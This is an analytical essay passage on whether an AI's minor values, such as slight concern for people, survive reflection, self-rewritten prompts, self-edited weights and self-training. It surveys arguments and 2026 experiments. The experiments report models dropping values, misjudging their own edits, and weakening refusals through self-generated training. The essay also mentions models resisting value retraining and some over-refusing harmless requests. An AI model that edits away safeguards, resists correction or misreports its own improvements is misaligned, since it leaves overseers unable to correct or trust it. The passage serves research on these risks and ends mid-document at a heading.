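Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he points out that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, from a vast amount of human text. Humans had no concept of spreading their genes until recently, so evolution could not have aimed them directly at that goal. An AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks learning the concept early makes it more likely to shape what the AI wants. He adds that anyone who treats bizarre behaviour by AIs as evidence of alien motives should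 also take into account the many cases where AIs behave well in unfamiliar situations.

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current AIs would look strange if we understood them. His point bears mostly on the premise that the AI has no attachment to its impulses. People write about curiosity and kindness with great affection, and a model that learned to write like them may have learned some of that affection too.

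The AI may also have learned only to write like humans. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it answered that it would like to remember past conversations better and have a deeper grasp of emotion. They consider this answer almost worthless as evidence, because language models also write that they are hungry. A model's praise of its own kindness would be equally weak evidence that it would protect that kindness when it could edit itself.

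Human-style attachment would not always help a minor value. Byrnes expects an AI with something like Approval Reward to change on reflection as much as people do, or perhaps more, because it would have more ways to modify itself. Such an AI might strengthen its concern for humans if it was proud of that concern, or try to get rid of it if it was embarrassed, perhaps because the concern seemed sentimental or arbitrary. An AI without pride or embarrassment would have neither reason to change it.

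### A small preference with many readings

Yudkowsky and Soares have a second argument, which would apply even if reflection never removed any preferences. Suppose one of an AI's millions of preferences is for "free people getting what they want". In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that the AI's other preferences would distort this one, and that the phrase has many readings, most of them bad for people.

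The distortion does not require hostility. In an invented example, giving a person what she wants now takes 100 units of resources, but the AI could use 5 units to alter her so that 1 more would make her perfectly content. If the AI only cares that people get what they want, both options satisfy that value equally, but altering her leaves 94 units for the AI's stronger values, so it alters her. The minor value is intact and fully satisfied, but the stronger values determined how it was satisfied.

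This would not happen if the AI's preference were for what people want now, since most people don't want to be altered. But other problems would then come up. Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples, which they offer as illustrations rather than predictions. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity would be gone the first time somebody wished for its destruction. It might satisfy people's spite and cruelty along with their love. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change but nudge them in directions of its own. Or it might move human minds into a computer and leave them alone there, and the first person to master the system would become a permanent dictator.

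They also distinguish a weak version of the right value from part of the right value. An AI with a complete but weak concern for people might use a tiny share of its resources to give them a good life, once more resources would no longer serve its stronger values. An AI with most human values but no preference for novelty might give them the same excellent day over and over, and more resources would only produce more repetitions.

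A rough calculation shows how much this could matter to the argument from messy minds. In the earlier example, a million independent preferences gave about a 63 percent chance of at least one kind preference. Suppose the AI also has to settle six questions about what the kind preference means, and has an even chance of settling each one acceptably. Only one kind preference in 64 would then be good for people, and the chance of having at least one such preference would fall below 2 percent.

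The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the AI settles each question separately, as if by tossing a coin. An AI that tried to do what people meant would get most of the answers right for that one reason, and it could ask people about the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that building such an AI should be possible in principle, but not with present methods or in a race.

Byrnes accepts Christiano's point that ordinary helpers try something else if people hate their help, but he attributes this attitude to Approval Reward. If he is right, an AI without anything similar might care about people without caring whether they like how it treats them.

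### How living people could lose their special place

An AI could also change what a value means without any stronger value pushing it to. Richard Ngo's 2023 essay *Value systematization* describes how an agent may come to see its older values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions, notices that many of them concern welfare, and ends up caring mainly about maximising it. If she used to value honesty strongly for its own sake, she may now lie whenever it is useful.

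In Ngo's account, an agent that reflects on its values balances making them simple against preserving the ones it already has, which he calls conservatism. He mentions that an AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might merge the two into "benevolence towards other agents". He seems to regard this as one of the better outcomes.

Suppose an AI spends a millionth of its resources on the 8 billion people now alive and also has a habit of cooperating with other AIs. On reflection, it decides that both are instances of wanting agents to get what they want, and it replaces both with this broader value. At first nothing changes for the people alive, because they are among the agents it can help.

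Later the AI becomes able to create digital minds, each of which takes a thousandth of the resources to satisfy that a living person does. The resources that could support 8 billion people could now support 8 trillion digital minds instead. If the AI wants as many satisfied agents as possible, it will choose the digital minds, and living people will get nothing. The concern is as strong as before and still gets the same share of resources, and the AI could sincerely describe itself as kinder than before.

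Living people would do better if the broader value covered only agents that already exist. If 8 trillion digital minds were already running and the AI divided its budget of a millionth of its resources equally, people would get about a thousandth of that budget, or a billionth of the AI's resources. By Greenblatt's estimate, that would still be enough to spare them. They would do better still if the AI's benevolence included a rule against harming existing agents to benefit new ones. How people fare therefore depends greatly on which generalisation the AI picks, and several look about equally simple.

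A preference for simplicity could also eliminate a minor value. Ngo considers an AI that merges all but one of its values into a single broad value, then drops the remaining one because it now looks disproportionately complicated. If an AI has ten equally complicated values, dropping one at the start would make the set 10 percent simpler. After the other nine have merged into a value no more complicated than any one of them, dropping the last would make the set 50 percent simpler. Both cases remove the same amount of complexity, so the merger adds pressure to drop the last value only if the AI cares about proportional reductions.

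Weak values are under the most pressure, because a weak value can take as much effort to describe as a strong one. If an AI would give up a thousandth of everything it values to have one fewer value to deal with, it would keep a value with a strength of 0.1 and drop one with a strength of a millionth.

### Why an agent would want simpler values

In the comments on Ngo's essay, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis asks why any agent would do this. An agent that values three things for their own sake gains nothing, by its own standards, from caring instead about a fourth thing that generates them. Its drive to systematize would have to be a value itself to override its existing values, and strong enough to defeat whole coalitions of them. Ruthenis adds that the simplest values are no values at all, so a desire for simplicity must have a limit.

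Ruthenis offers another explanation for why people's concern for others broadens. Suppose an agent cares about two friends, Bob and Alice, and starts making plans on the scale of countries. It is easier to think about the whole economy than about two individuals, so the agent aims to make everyone richer. An ideal agent would remember that it was doing this for Bob and Alice and check from time to time that they were benefiting. Humans forget their original reason and come to care about people in general. If Ruthenis is right, an AI with a good memory might never go from caring about living people to caring about all agents.

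Ngo answers that older values are often too vague to keep as they are. Before Darwin, people could see that animals suited their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was mixed up with theology, and Darwin's theory changed the idea itself. Similarly, an agent with two moral rules may have no procedure for deciding what to do when they conflict. Ngo expects a highly capable mind to notice which parts of its thinking don't make sense and correct them.

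Ruthenis and Ngo disagree about an agent that wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute. Ruthenis says the agent will still want this after it learns what the whole machine does. Ngo replies that the gear may wear down, or have its atoms replaced one by one, until it isn't clear what counts as the same gear. It may then be simpler for the agent to care about whichever gear moves the piston. Ruthenis would say the agent had found out what it valued all along, not that its values had changed.

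The same questions arise about living people, whose atoms are also replaced over time. An AI that cares about the people now alive will have to decide whether an upload of a woman is still her, and whether she is still the same person after a thousand years of gradual change. It might conclude that it had really cared about a certain kind of mind, and that new minds would do just as well. The result for the woman would be the same whether the AI had changed its values or discovered what they already were.

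Even so, an agent doesn't have to resolve every vague case. Another commenter on *Value systematization* asks why it couldn't follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people often do. Ngo notes that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food. He also expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than humans, because a large neural network has more room and more data than a brain, so an AI has less need to keep things simple. He agrees that the idea is very speculative.

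Ruthenis thinks an agent might delete a value that never affects what it does. He gives the example of a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The psychopath always wants money and power more, so he trains himself out of the urge and no longer has to think about it. A concern for humans would be deleted for this reason only if it never changed a decision. A concern with a strength of a millionth would lead the agent to spare people if sparing them set back its other values by a billionth. Ruthenis suggests that an agent could rewrite a value that only occasionally changes its decisions so that the value is active only on those occasions, which would save effort without changing what the agent does.

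### Self-modification without guard rails

Ngo mostly describes what training might do to an AI, though he also considers an AI that reasons about which new values would best fit its old ones. One commenter liked the essay as an account of how values drift during training, but not of how they change through self-reflection. Ngo asked why not, since it seemed to describe human reflection well. The commenter replied that an AI that suddenly gained the ability to modify itself might go through a short period of changing its values for idiosyncratic reasons, without the guard rails that humans have.

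The commenter did not list these guard rails, but some are easy to guess. A woman who concludes late at night that kindness is a weakness will wake up with much the same feelings, and her friends will argue with her. An AI that can rewrite itself could act on the same conclusion within minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws* that an AI might undo its developers' early progress towards humane goals "in an afternoon".

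Another commenter warned against judging such changes by human experience. People know roughly how much an adult can change by reading a few articles in a day. A comparable amount of further training could change an AI far more or far less, in ways that are hard to predict.

Chance could play a large part in which values survive. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know several adults who trace their personal philosophy to a thought they had at around the age of six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later if something had interrupted them. Childhood memories are not very reliable, and nothing in these accounts suggests that such accidents favour cruelty over kindness. But if an AI's first edits to itself depended as much on what it happened to be thinking about, even someone who knew the strength of all its values might be unable to predict which it would keep.

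Ngo thinks developers may deliberately make AIs conservative about changing their values, because a system whose core motives kept shifting would be unreliable. An AI that was conservative enough would also want to keep this safeguard once it could remove it.

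## Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Researchers can already study a mild form of self-modification. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a language model receives before each conversation, such as to be brief or to refuse certain requests. In two studies from 2026, researchers let models rewrite such instructions over many rounds. The models could not change their own parameters, so the results are only limited evidence about minor values.

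### Six models starting from an empty prompt

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and the tools to change it. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one and tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either committed the draft, which became the prompt for the next round, or declared that it had finished. If the model did not stop, the run normally ended after 20 rounds.

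Each model did three assignments, three times each, for a total of 54 runs. Freedom mode set no goal, and its instructions described doing nothing as a valid choice. In happiness mode the model's task was to make itself happier, and in improvement mode it was to make itself better, in whatever sense it chose. The table gives the number of runs in which the model declared that it had finished.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | All runs |
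|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |

The two Claude models stopped after about three rounds on average and rejected roughly 70 percent of their own drafts. GPT-4o committed 243 of its 252 drafts. With only three runs per cell, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between these models is unlikely to be due to chance.

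A model that stops after two or three rounds gives its values few opportunities to change. The Claude runs therefore provide little evidence about whether a value would last through prolonged editing, and the longer runs are more informative.

### The run of 101 rounds

Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's improvement runs to 101 rounds to see whether the model would ever stop, and it did not. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but its wording kept changing. In round 50, for example, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering", while the same eight sections remained. GPT-4o described this as a significant improvement in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. Across GPT-4o's improvement runs, about 30 percent of the distinct words in a typical prompt were new.

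Stroganov checked whether such changes affected the model's answers. For each of 20 changes that GPT-4o had committed, he generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new, then had GPT-4o pick the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and its choice flipped with the order all 20 times. Although the prompt had changed continually, GPT-4o's judgments showed no reliable difference between the old and new answers.

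### The values that most models wrote down

Stroganov identified the values in the prompts by having a language model split the first and last prompt of every run into short statements and name the theme of each. A value counted as shared if it appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Clarity, curiosity and honesty met this threshold, but helpfulness did not, because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. Honesty here includes accuracy and transparency, the terms GPT-4o tended to use.

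The first prompts the models wrote already included the values of clarity, curiosity and honesty. No model wrote down a value that favoured deception, manipulation or seeking power.

These are prominent values, however, and a minor value would probably be among the themes that came up rarely. Stroganov's categories covered 79 percent of about 2,600 value statements. The other 550 or so expressed many different rare themes, which he did not track individually. The prompts also don't show how strongly a model holds a value, since it can write "be curious" whether it cares about curiosity a great deal or hardly at all.

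The omissions are also hard to interpret. Sonnet did not embrace safety as a value in any of its nine runs, but the Claude models wrote safety into their prompts as a rule to follow. Counting only embraced values would therefore wrongly suggest that Sonnet had left safety out.

Some prompts expressed concern for people. GPT-4o wrote down care and empathy in many more of its runs than any other model did. The Claude models sometimes described people as partners whose wellbeing matters, and GPT-5.1 described them as potential victims to protect from harm. But the prompts mentioned people in general far less often than they mentioned the user the model was serving, and most models expressed no consistent attitude towards people in general.

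Averaged over the models, 99 percent of prompts mentioned the user in improvement mode, but only 31 percent did in happiness mode. For the Claude models, Grok-4 and GPT-4o, fewer than 10 percent did in happiness mode. The happiness instructions invited this omission by stating that the goal was to make the model happier, not the user. Mentions of people in general hardly depended on the mode.

### Values that disappeared, and whether they returned

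Stroganov also used groups of keywords to track values from round to round. He treated four groups as core values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty (acknowledging what the model does not know). In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of these appeared in one prompt and was missing from the next. Six runs ended after a single prompt and so had no chance to drop a value. Leaving them out gives a fairer figure of 22 in 48, or nearly half.

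Keywords are a crude measure. The safety group includes the letters "harm", for example, so a prompt that only stopped using the word "harmony" could be counted as having dropped safety.

The Claude models mostly lost values by shortening their prompts. In one happiness run, Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This removed the language about helpfulness and uncertainty. Sonnet tested the eight-word prompt in more than 15 scenarios and found that it performed no worse than with a 50-word version. If that is right, the deleted text had little effect, and the model's training was enough to produce the behaviour.

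GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro lost values in a different way, by adding and removing value words at a roughly constant rate. Stroganov does not report how often each value was dropped or came back. But he tracked only fourteen groups of keywords, and a model that kept adding groups for 20 rounds would soon run out of new ones, so some values probably returned. In the run of 101 rounds, the more careful classification covered only the first and last prompts, so honesty could have left the prompt and come back several times in between.

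In one of its happiness runs, Gemini invented a series of characters for itself and returned to one of them three times. It called itself the Gardener in round 5, and something similar in rounds 11, 15 and 20. In between, it became the Weaver, the Prism and the Resonance, criticizing the previous character each time. It described the Weaver's tapestry as beautiful but dead, so the Gardener would help things grow. It then replaced the Gardener with the Resonance because the Gardener seemed to carry a burden of responsibility. None of these rejections was final, just as a lapse is not final for Ainslie's smoker.

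### Coding agents with editable values

In the second study, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) wrote the agents' values and measured how well the agents then performed. They had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Only the code and notes the agent saved carried over between sessions.

An instruction file told the agent to choose whichever change to the program best advanced its values. The file contained one of four short statements, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values:

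- Openness favoured bold changes and keeping several approaches alive.
- Conservation favoured small, well-tested steps and stopping once a problem was solved.
- Enhancement favoured beating the existing record.
- Transcendence favoured the good of everyone the work might reach.

Some agents instead received either a placebo passage of similar length about pleasures such as the smell of rain on warm stone, or a sentence saying they had no inherent values. Each of the six conditions had ten runs.

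Liang and colleagues used six tasks but tested editable values on only one, a problem from a programming contest. The program receives a map of mackerel and sardines and has two seconds to draw a polygon around part of it. The polygon's sides must be parallel to the axes, and its perimeter is limited. The program gains a point for every mackerel inside and loses one for every sardine. The final score is the sum over 150 maps that the agent never saw.

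In the fixed runs, the software restored the original values before every session. In the editable runs, the agent could revise its values each session and carry the new version forward. These are the mean final scores:

| Starting values | Fixed | Editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
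| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst means was 60,383 points with fixed values and 20,391 points, about a third as much, with editable values. Openness fell and conservation rose, and the researchers detected no change in the other four.

Agents given openness values outscored agents with no values by 21,707 points when the values were fixed and by 4,867 when they were editable, so about 22 percent of the advantage remained. Agents given conservation values kept about 40 percent of their disadvantage. One possible reason for the gap between these percentages is that an agent told to take small steps is also less inclined to rewrite its values, while an agent told that transformation is good is more inclined to. The study didn't test this, and with ten runs per condition the gap could easily be chance.

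The narrowing is suggestive but not conclusive. The p-values were 0.009 for the fall in openness and 0.045 for the rise in conservation, and neither meets the threshold of about 0.008 that a strict correction for six comparisons would require. The highest and lowest of six averages are also usually partly due to luck, so they would probably have moved towards the middle in a second set of runs even without any editing. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole original gap, because every fixed openness run scored higher than every fixed conservation run.

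### What the agents did to their values

Liang and colleagues made only a preliminary reading of the revised statements. Most had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. This alone could explain the narrowing, because ten agents that began with different philosophies and ended with detailed advice about drawing polygons would probably write similar programs.

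The openness and conservation statements are mostly about how to work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to drop its curiosity, a general impulse, once it has a more precise method, and an agent that replaced these statements with better advice would be doing the same thing. Replacing them does not show that the agent would also drop something it cared about for its own sake. Openness fits this reading slightly less well, because it had been raising scores and lost most of its effect anyway. But each agent saw only its own run, so one that started with openness could not have known that its starting values were the best of the six.

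Transcendence and the placebo are more like minor values. Concern for strangers and fondness for rain have little to do with enclosing mackerel, so an agent that judged its values by the score would have no reason to keep them and little reason to delete them. Their scores did not change detectably, but this does not show that the agents kept these values, because an agent could have deleted every word about strangers and still written an equally good program. It would be useful to check how many of the revised placebos still mentioned rain.

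### How fixed parameters can restore a value

In the fixed runs, the software enforced the values by overwriting the agent's file each time. The editable runs removed the overwriting, but the model itself remained a form of enforcement, because every session began with the same Claude Opus 5 and edits to the file could not change its parameters. Stroganov's models also kept the same parameters throughout.

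Rewriting the instructions leaves the model's parameters fixed, and these already contain whatever tendencies training produced. If the model deletes a line about honesty, it starts the next round as inclined as before to write about honesty, and to be honest without the line. The fixed parameters therefore enforce those tendencies, somewhat as the body brings back a dieter's hunger.

Stroganov asked five of the models about their values, without any system prompt or editing, and compared their answers with the prompts they had written for themselves. (Gemini's original model was no longer available.) Every model's prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. The differences were small, partly because nearly every model mentioned most of the fourteen groups of values. Still, the models seem to have mostly written down values they already had.

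This bears on Goertzel's test of deleting the sentence that states a value and waiting to see whether anything restores it. Stroganov's models began with no such sentence, and most wrote one in the first round. The improvement instructions asked them which values they wanted to preserve, which would itself prompt them to list some. The freedom instructions didn't ask this, yet 63 percent of the prompts in a typical freedom run still contained words about honesty.

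*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play characters that partly opposed its training. Twenty-five characters, from deeply helpful to ruthless, competed for water in a simulated desert, and each could revise a file that described its own values and moral limits. The three runs varied how much a character had to experience before it could reflect. Across them, only 8 of the 75 characters changed their files. In two of the runs, the ruthless group gained two rules that protected others, and in the third it gained none.

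Haiku's training may have influenced how it played the role. But the prompt showed the original and current files side by side, which may have suggested that a character should develop, and a harsh desert is a familiar setting for stories about moral growth. Ng and colleagues say they would need a comparison without assigned characters to separate these explanations.

The parameters' influence may also appear within a single conversation. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told three models to be cold or sarcastic and ran them through 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each. They report that models tend to return to their default style. However, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes language models' trained default character as somewhat fragile, because deliberate prompting can push a model away from it and some ordinary conversations make it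 drift. The parameters pull a model towards its defaults, but a prompt or a conversation can overcome that pull for a while.

### Where the comparison with hunger fails

Hunger grows when a person neglects it, but nothing in a fixed network grows stronger because a prompt leaves it out. The model is just as likely to write a value back into the prompt after fifty rounds of rewriting as after one, unless other changes to the prompt affect that tendency.

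A constant tendency can still make a large difference. Suppose a model drops a certain value from its prompt with probability 0.2 in each round when it is present, and writes it back with probability 0.1 in each round when it is missing. Over a long run, the prompt will contain the value in 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one third, of the rounds, and that share won't shrink as the run continues. If nothing could write the value back, the chance that it was still there after 20 rounds would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, even though the model drops it at the same rate. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how a value could look durable in a study like Stroganov's and be lost quickly by an AI that could also edit whatever restores it.

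In one respect, fixed parameters protect a value better than hunger does. They influence the model's behaviour directly, so a model can still answer kindly even if it never writes about kindness in its prompt.

Other parts of a system can also preserve a value, including a new one its developers don't want. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive action. While the new description was in place, the model stored memories of users who liked speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

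A second model scored the answers for decisiveness. The average was 2.0 with the careful description and 7.0 with the decisive one and its memories. After the careful description returned, the average fell only to 5.4, so about two thirds of the change remained. The experiment used five test questions and one model as judge, so the exact fraction is unreliable. But it shows that restoring a sentence about a value doesn't necessarily restore the behaviour.

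Tallam thinks training usually has more influence than a model's edits to its own description. A model that edits its description changes an instruction, but its parameters determine how it interprets that instruction. An AI that changed its parameters could therefore respond differently to a sentence about caring for humans, even if it kept the sentence word for word.

### Written values and actual conduct

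A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of what it will do, even when its parameters are fixed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with what they did (r = 0.04). When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but they did about as well when asked about capable AI agents in general. They also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

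*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also found a weak match between the values that models report and the ones they act on, in a test based on Schwartz's theory. The match was weak in people too. So a model that keeps "honesty" in its prompt for a hundred rounds may still not act honestly. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring programs, but a score for catching mackerel is weak evidence of what a model would do with power over people.

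A model that edits itself also has to judge whether an edit helped, and the models in Stroganov's study were often bad at this. GPT-5.1 committed a series of changes as improvements, but when it compared the old and new prompts blind, it favoured the old prompt eight times and the new one three times, with seven results too close to call. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models explained or evaluated their changes and found none in which a model considered that a difference in its own tests might be random.

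These mistakes are easy to undo, because deleting a bad prompt restores the original model. An AI that edited its own parameters on such weak evidence could lose a slight concern for people without noticing, and could recover it only if someone had kept a copy of the old parameters.

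## An agent that edits its own parameters

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter language model rewrite some of its own parameters and test each change before keeping it. In the studies of self-written prompts, the model's fixed parameters could restore a value it had deleted from its instructions, but this agent can change its parameters too.

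The agent works in a text-only simulated household, where a typical task is to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. It has 50 steps per task, and each reply can be up to 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If a reply reaches that limit before naming an action, the agent wastes the step. Between stretches of work, the agent can study and edit itself during a period the researchers call a night.

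### The night that produced an edit

The agent kept an edit on its second night. It started with a record of 128 practice tasks, in which 1,366 of its 4,418 steps had produced no action. It used code to read the record and found that its reply in every one of those steps had hit the 512-token limit. It had often settled on a sensible action and then reconsidered until it reached the limit. The end of each cut-off reply went into the next prompt, which made the next reply more likely to hit the limit too.

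The agent then looked for a cause inside its network. It reran some steps where it had been concise and some where it had been cut off, and compared its hidden states, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The average difference between the two sets gave it a direction, a pattern in those numbers that distinguishes short replies from long ones.

The agent's first edits, to the last layer of the network and to layer 48, had no detectable effect. An edit to layer 16 seemed to make replies slightly longer, so the agent tried a stronger edit in the opposite direction, and wasted steps clearly fell. The strongest version made the agent's actions more repetitive, so it settled on a milder one.

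The final edit changed one of the network's 1,184 tensors, which are blocks of parameters. If W is the old tensor and u is the direction, the new tensor is

W + 10uuᵀW

This multiplies the layer's output along u by eleven and leaves its output in all other directions unchanged.

In each test, the edited and unedited versions did the same practice tasks with the same random seeds. The edited version did clearly better in five of the thirteen tests, and the unedited version in none. The agent then asked for a final comparison on 256 tasks it had not been able to practise on. Wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points. The researchers had told the agent to keep an edit only if it clearly reduced the problem and did not clearly reduce the share of tasks completed, so it kept this one. The overnight run took 7.7 hours on one graphics processor.

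### One success in four nights

Fan and colleagues then ran both versions on new household tasks, 48 times each. The edited agent completed 45.2 percent and the unedited agent 41.6 percent, a gain of 3.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2). The edited agent succeeded more often than the unedited one on 60 percent of the tasks and less often on 29 percent.

On the other three nights, the agent kept no edits. On the fourth night, it appeared to complete more tasks in its own tests, but it did no better on the reserved tasks, so it discarded the edit. The researchers describe the result as continual self-improvement, but so far the agent has made one improvement and added nothing to it on the two nights that followed.

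Three smaller models from the same family made no lasting edit. The 4-billion-parameter model ran 15 tests, 14 of which went clearly against its edits, and then gave up. The 9-billion-parameter model ran no tests, and its edit made no clear difference on the reserved tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model completed only 7.8 percent of its practice tasks, too few to measure an improvement, so the researchers did not give it a night.

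*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports similar results in mathematics. A 27-billion-parameter model could make itself 6.6 points more accurate on 490 new problems. A 9-billion-parameter model, working without a final check on reserved problems, submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 percent to zero.

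### What a test of housework can miss

The reserved tasks protect the agent's ability to do housework. They would not reveal that an edit had made it less honest or less concerned about people, because putting a mug in a cabinet rarely depends on either. An agent that would never deliberately delete a minor value could still lose one as a side effect of an edit that passed every test. Fan and colleagues report no such loss, but they did not test for one.

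The edit they describe affects the length of replies and also gives the agent fewer second thoughts. The share of its replies without a "Wait", "However" or "Actually" rose from 42 to 48 percent. In the household this is an improvement, since 95 percent of the unedited agent's replies with three or more of these words ran out of room. But in other work, an agent may notice only on second thought that its plan would hurt somebody. A strong value would probably influence the plan from the start, while a weak one might come up only on reconsideration. This is speculation, and a test that rewards quick action would not settle it.

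Even if the test included the minor value, it could still miss the loss of that value. Suppose a slight concern for people changes what the agent does in one task out of a thousand. The chance that none of 256 reserved tasks is affected by the concern is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77 percent, so an edit could remove the concern completely and the test would usually show no difference. Researchers would have to choose tasks in which the concern matters.

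In one case in the mathematics study, the model's tests missed damage caused by its own repair. Fan and colleagues used noise to overwrite part of one tensor in a copy of the model, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. The model identified the damaged tensor and repaired it, but also altered 19 healthy ones. The copy solved 33 percent of new problems with all these changes and 55 percent with only the change to the damaged tensor, close to the original model's 58.5 percent. The model had compared its repair with a copy that solved nothing, so the repair looked like a success despite the harm from the extra changes.

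The model had tried that repair only on written mathematics problems, but the repair also raised the copy's accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7 to 70 percent. A harmful effect could spread beyond the tests in the same way.

### Two edits with the same test score

A small experiment shows how an edit can remove a weaker consideration while appearing to do exactly what its designer wanted. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) trained six simple models to choose between two workshops. One workshop would help fewer people, but the organisers had promised to run it. The models treated keeping an ordinary promise as worth about as much as helping 12 more people, and keeping a formal pledge as worth about as much as helping 24 more.

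Ji wanted the models to give promises less weight, but not to ignore them. One edit reduced the weight of an ordinary promise to 2.5 people and that of a pledge to 4.5. Another edit, a shortcut, made the models choose whichever workshop they thought would help more people. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models made each choice, whichever workshop came first in the question.

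| Choice | Before editing | Reduced strength | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a promise to help 3–6 more people | 8.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Keeps a promise when 1–2 more would benefit | 91.7 | 91.7 | 0 |
| Breaks a pledge to help 5–6 more people | 0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Keeps a pledge when 1–4 more would benefit | 100 | 100 | 16.7 |

A test that included only the larger differences would score the two edits the same. The smaller differences show that the shortcut has removed any concern for promises as such. The models are artificial, and Ji knew in advance which numbers controlled the trade-off. Nobody has a complete list of a large language model's minor values, so it would be much harder to choose cases that distinguish a good edit from a destructive one.

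### When models train themselves

Systems that learn from their own output provide more direct evidence of accidental loss. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined several of these. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them, and trains on the results. The study measured how often models responded safely to harmful requests before and after such training.

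Safety declined in every tested model that had trained on data it generated itself. Two of the models, checked every ten steps over 200 steps of training, became gradually less safe even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training then raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original rate. Another system, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

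Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, measured the decline in three small models. After 500 steps of training on problems they had generated themselves, the models refused far fewer harmful requests:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Nobody designed this training to weaken refusals, and these models have a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests. Evidently, even a strong tendency can erode when training neither rewards nor tests it. But a model may refuse without caring about anyone, so these results are only indirect evidence about values.

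Training also differs from the edit Fan and colleagues studied because it usually adjusts most of a network's parameters a little, whereas their agent changed one tensor along one direction. But a small edit can still be harmful. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction, which an edit of similar form can remove.

Narrow training can also change values that seem unrelated to it. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other areas. Shao and colleagues point out that those researchers chose insecure examples on purpose, while the models that trained themselves lost some of their safety without anyone making such a choice.

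An agent's changes to itself can help as well as harm. In *SEABench* (2026), a set of stress tests for self-evolving agents, those that had changed themselves failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32 percent, while unchanged agents failed 833, or 24 percent. Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one failed in 242. An accidental change might therefore strengthen a minor value, and a value with a strength of a millionth has much more room to grow than to shrink. These figures don't show how often such strengthening would happen.

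Self-training can also make agents safer if it targets safety. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), agents learned from their own safety failures over two rounds. They complied with fewer harmful requests after each round and completed more tasks while under attack. This supports the view that the outcome depends on what the process measures. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe even when they learned from harmless experience. Adding examples of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

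Some models have acted to keep their values from being trained away, but a model can do this only if it notices that a value is at risk.

### Protecting a value during an edit

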